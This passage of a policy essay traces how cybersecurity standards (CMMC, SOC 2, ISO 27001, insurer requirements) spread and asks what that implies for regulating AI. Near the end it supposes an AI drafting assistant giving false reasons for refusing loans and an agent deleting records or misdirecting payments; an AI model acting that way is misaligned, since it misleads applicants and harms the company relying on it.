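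The department had meanwhile designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would test the controls. It started the program in 2019, revised it heavily, and began putting it into contracts on November 10, 2025. The first phase required self-assessments. The second, due a year later, would have required many suppliers doing sensitive work to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. This would have moved them from a claimed level 4 to level 5.

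### Certificates before the pause

Few suppliers had certificates as the second phase approached. NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2* counts 431 by late October 2025, while the department expected about 80,000 organizations to need one. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reports 896 final and 36 conditional certificates in February 2026, with another 110 assessments in progress.

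On the February figures, about 1.2% of the companies that needed a CMMC Level 2 certificate had one. *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, published that spring by the IT company Infonaligy, implies 1.4%, but its count probably includes companies that had not yet passed, because 1,042 is exactly the sum of the 896 final certificates, the 36 conditional ones and the 110 unfinished assessments. The number of certified companies had more than doubled in four months, which suggests that the approaching deadline was prompting at least some suppliers to get certified.

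Vendors disagree about what held back the rest. Infonaligy blames the wait for an assessor. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* blames unprepared suppliers, because assessors completed 125 certifications in February but had capacity for 1,496. Each explanation helps its vendor sell services, and the figures are consistent with both. Readiness was the immediate problem, since assessors were working far below capacity. At 125 certifications a month, certifying everyone would have taken about 50 years. Even at full capacity it would have taken more than four years, so assessors would soon have been in short supply if many suppliers had become ready at once.

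### The pause

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the second phase of CMMC. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research had suggested that the program would drive many businesses out of defense work. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reports a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800.

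The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, still requires self-assessments. A supplier with sensitive information must check itself against the 110 requirements every three years and affirm each year that it complies. The department can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause in September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, more than half of them in favor of the pause. Davies argued that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment checks security at one point in time, while attackers keep adapting. She also objected that CMMC protects data but not factory-floor machinery.

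The Target case supports Davies on the first point, but it is a poor argument for relying on self-assessment. Self-assessment is also a check at one point in time, and it comes from the company with the most to gain from a good score. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores in August even as those scores reached a record high. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) describes two surveys by the security companies Kiteworks and CyberSheath that found the same pattern.

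The dispute over cost is more revealing than the dispute over assessments because it suggests that some suppliers had not met security requirements that had been in their contracts for years. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about the price of software licences, specialized systems and documentation, which are mostly costs of meeting those requirements. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty in meeting existing standards. A supplier that already had all 110 controls running would mainly have had to pay for the assessment and related staff time. If certification would cost a supplier hundreds of thousands of dollars in new equipment and software, its earlier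 assurances of compliance were probably too optimistic.

The suspension is not a repeal. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force has outlined short- and medium-term steps, which Hive Systems says include a narrower restart of the second phase. None had been approved by the end of October.

Many suppliers have continued despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, in which most respondents already had a certificate or were still working toward one, and spending had barely changed. Respondents are likely to be more committed to certification than the average supplier. They may also expect the requirement to return, or have large customers who want the certificate anyway. If certification keeps growing through 2027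 without a deadline, that would be good evidence that customer demand can sustain it.

### Customers' questionnaires

The thieves who robbed Target got into its network with the password of a company that maintained its refrigeration. Cases like this gave large companies a reason to question every supplier with access to their systems or data. Two documents became standard answers to those questions. One is ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that companies can be certified against. The number of certificates in the ISO Survey rose from about 5,800 at the end of 2006 to about 71,500 at the end of 2022.

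American software companies more often use a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the accountants' association AICPA. An independent accountant examines the company's security controls and, if the customer wants, other controls such as those for privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests that failed. A buyer who reads a Type 2 report can see evidence of level 4, whereas an ISO certificate gives only the auditor's overall conclusion. Companies usually share these reports in confidence, so there is no public count of them.

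No generally applicable law requires either document. Their spread is the best evidence that questionnaires alone could make ISO/IEC 42001 routine among AI vendors. All three have the same limits, though. Companies that sell to households face little pressure from questionnaires, and the scope of any of these documents may leave out the system a customer cares about.

### What insurers began to require

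Cyber insurance was spreading before insurers became strict. GAO found that the share of one large broker's clients that bought it rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. Then ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, made cyber insurance much less profitable. In late April 2021, criminals entered Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account that had no multifactor authentication. They launched ransomware on May 7, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

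Insurers raised prices, which more than doubled for American buyers in the year to late 2021. They also began to refuse applicants who lacked certain security controls. They most often required multifactor authentication, particularly for remote access and administrators' accounts. They also asked for software that detects intruders on individual computers, backups that an attacker on the network can't reach, and prompt fixes for known vulnerabilities.

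Insurers mostly took the applicant's word about its security and checked after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multifactor authentication for remote and administrative access but used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. An applicant who exaggerates to an insurer therefore risks losing cover when it needs it, a harsher penalty than most companies face for an inaccurate AI policy. State safe harbours work in a similar way, since a company has to prove its program after the breach.

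Some evidence suggests that companies responded to insurers' demands. In a 2022 survey for the security company Sophos, 97% of organizations with cyber insurance said they had improved their defenses to get better terms, and 64% had bought new technology or services. Customers of a security company might be expected to say this, and ransomware itself gave them a reason to improve. In the British government's yearly survey, which includes many small firms, about 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication in 2025, only slightly more than two years earlier. Insurers' demands probably raised the use of specific controls among larger companies that wanted cover, and had much less effect on everyone else. Insurance prices have been falling since 2023, so insurers competing for customers may be less inclined to turn applicants away.

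### How managers choose an approach

*Selecting Cybersecurity Risk Identification and Assessment Approaches for Critical Infrastructure* (Janzen, 2025), a University of Maryland dissertation, examines how managers choose a framework, whereas adoption surveys usually record only whether a company has one. Janzen interviewed 22 cybersecurity managers and then surveyed 216, from middle managers to top executives, across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

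Approaches from NIST and ISO were common, but most managers used several approaches at once. They often paired a NIST or ISO approach with something more specialized, such as the mandatory rules for the electricity grid, or more flexible, such as a short list of basic controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Many had built their own mixture. Companies that say they "use NIST" in a survey will therefore be doing quite different things.

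Consultants were pivotal in developing, selecting and often carrying out these approaches. A regional lender that uses AI may therefore adopt some version of NIST's Map function without having heard of it, if its consultant uses it. Managers also tended not to measure risk in the ways they considered ideal. Those who used the same approach were often alike in other ways, including whether an insurer had set requirements and whether accounting or finance staff took part. The framework's own characteristics therefore only partly explained which approach managers used.

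All the participants were already cybersecurity managers, so the study can't explain why some companies have nobody in that job. The association between insurance requirements and a particular approach also doesn't show that insurers caused the choice, since companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with. Still, the findings fit the history of card payments and defense contracts, in which the company's situation had more influence than the merits of the document.

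### Whether any of this reduced breaches

The evidence for the NIST framework itself is thin. ExecutiveGov reports that 12 organizations told GAO in 2020 about benefits such as better identification of risks, but the agencies responsible for their sectors could not provide figures on improvement. Accounts from organizations willing to describe their experience do not test whether the framework works.

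For the card standard, PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security* reports Verizon's finding that no organization whose breach it investigated was fully compliant at the time. This suggests that compliance helps, because more than half of organizations were compliant at interim checks in that period, and some of them should have been among the victims if compliance made no difference. But investigators who know that thieves got in will look until they find a gap, while routine assessors have no such clue. Target, for example, had passed its assessment before it was breached.

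The evidence for individual controls is better. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multifactor authentication cut the risk of an attacker taking over an account by about 99%. That year the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims, and found that companies using multifactor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Both figures could be right, because the first concerns one account, while a company has thousands of accounts, may protect only some of them, and can be attacked in other ways. Microsoft and Marsh McLennan also both sell related products. The broker's comparison is closer to what a company wants to know, though it can't fully separate the effect of multifactor authentication from other differences between companies that use it and those that don't.

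### How far the AI comparison goes

The history of cybersecurity supports the idea that a voluntary framework can make it easier to introduce enforced requirements later, but gives much less support to the idea that the framework itself will become the requirement. The Pentagon held its suppliers to a document with 110 requirements, each of which an assessor can find met or unmet, instead of requiring them to align with the Cybersecurity Framework. Insurers chose a handful of controls. A hospital or bank that wants something similar from its AI suppliers will need a list at least that specific, and the 72 subcategories of NIST's AI framework are not that specific.

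Suppliers overstated their security in self-assessments even when they had a contractual duty and a deadline. The AI maturity scores that executives give their own companies deserve at least as much doubt, because they involve no such duty and no audit.

The comparison fails mainly because companies notice breaches. If criminals lock the invented lender's files, it can't make loans that day. If they steal its customers' records, state laws require it to tell them, and it will pay for lawyers, repairs and perhaps a ransom. Insurers see the claims and learn which controls the victims lacked. But if the drafting assistant gives a false reason for refusing a loan, the applicant may never find out, the lender loses almost nothing, and no insurer receives a claim.

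Some cybersecurity harms fall on others as well. Card fraud is costly to the banks that issued the cards, and a stolen weapon drawing harms the military more than the supplier that lost it. Outsiders imposed the toughest conditions in these two areas, and could do so because those who stood to lose had contracts with the companies. A refused loan applicant has no contract with the lender and no say in its controls. An investor who buys the lender's loans has a contract and could insist on tests, but would worry about borrowers who default, not good borrowers the lender turned away. Regulators would have to set conditions on those applicants' behalf.

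Controls are also harder to specify for AI. Multifactor authentication protects a lender and a hospital in much the same way, so an insurer can ask both the same question about it. Whether an assistant misreads a self-employed applicant's tax return depends on the particular assistant and applicants, and insurers have no standard question about that. The nearest equivalent might be to ask when staff last practiced switching the system off.

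The cybersecurity precedent should therefore work best for AI failures that hurt the company using the system, such as an agent that deletes records or sends a payment to the wrong account. Insurers can count the losses from these failures, and a few have begun to write terms for them. Unfair refusals and false explanations are more likely to continue unnoticed unless someone outside the company has the power to look for them.
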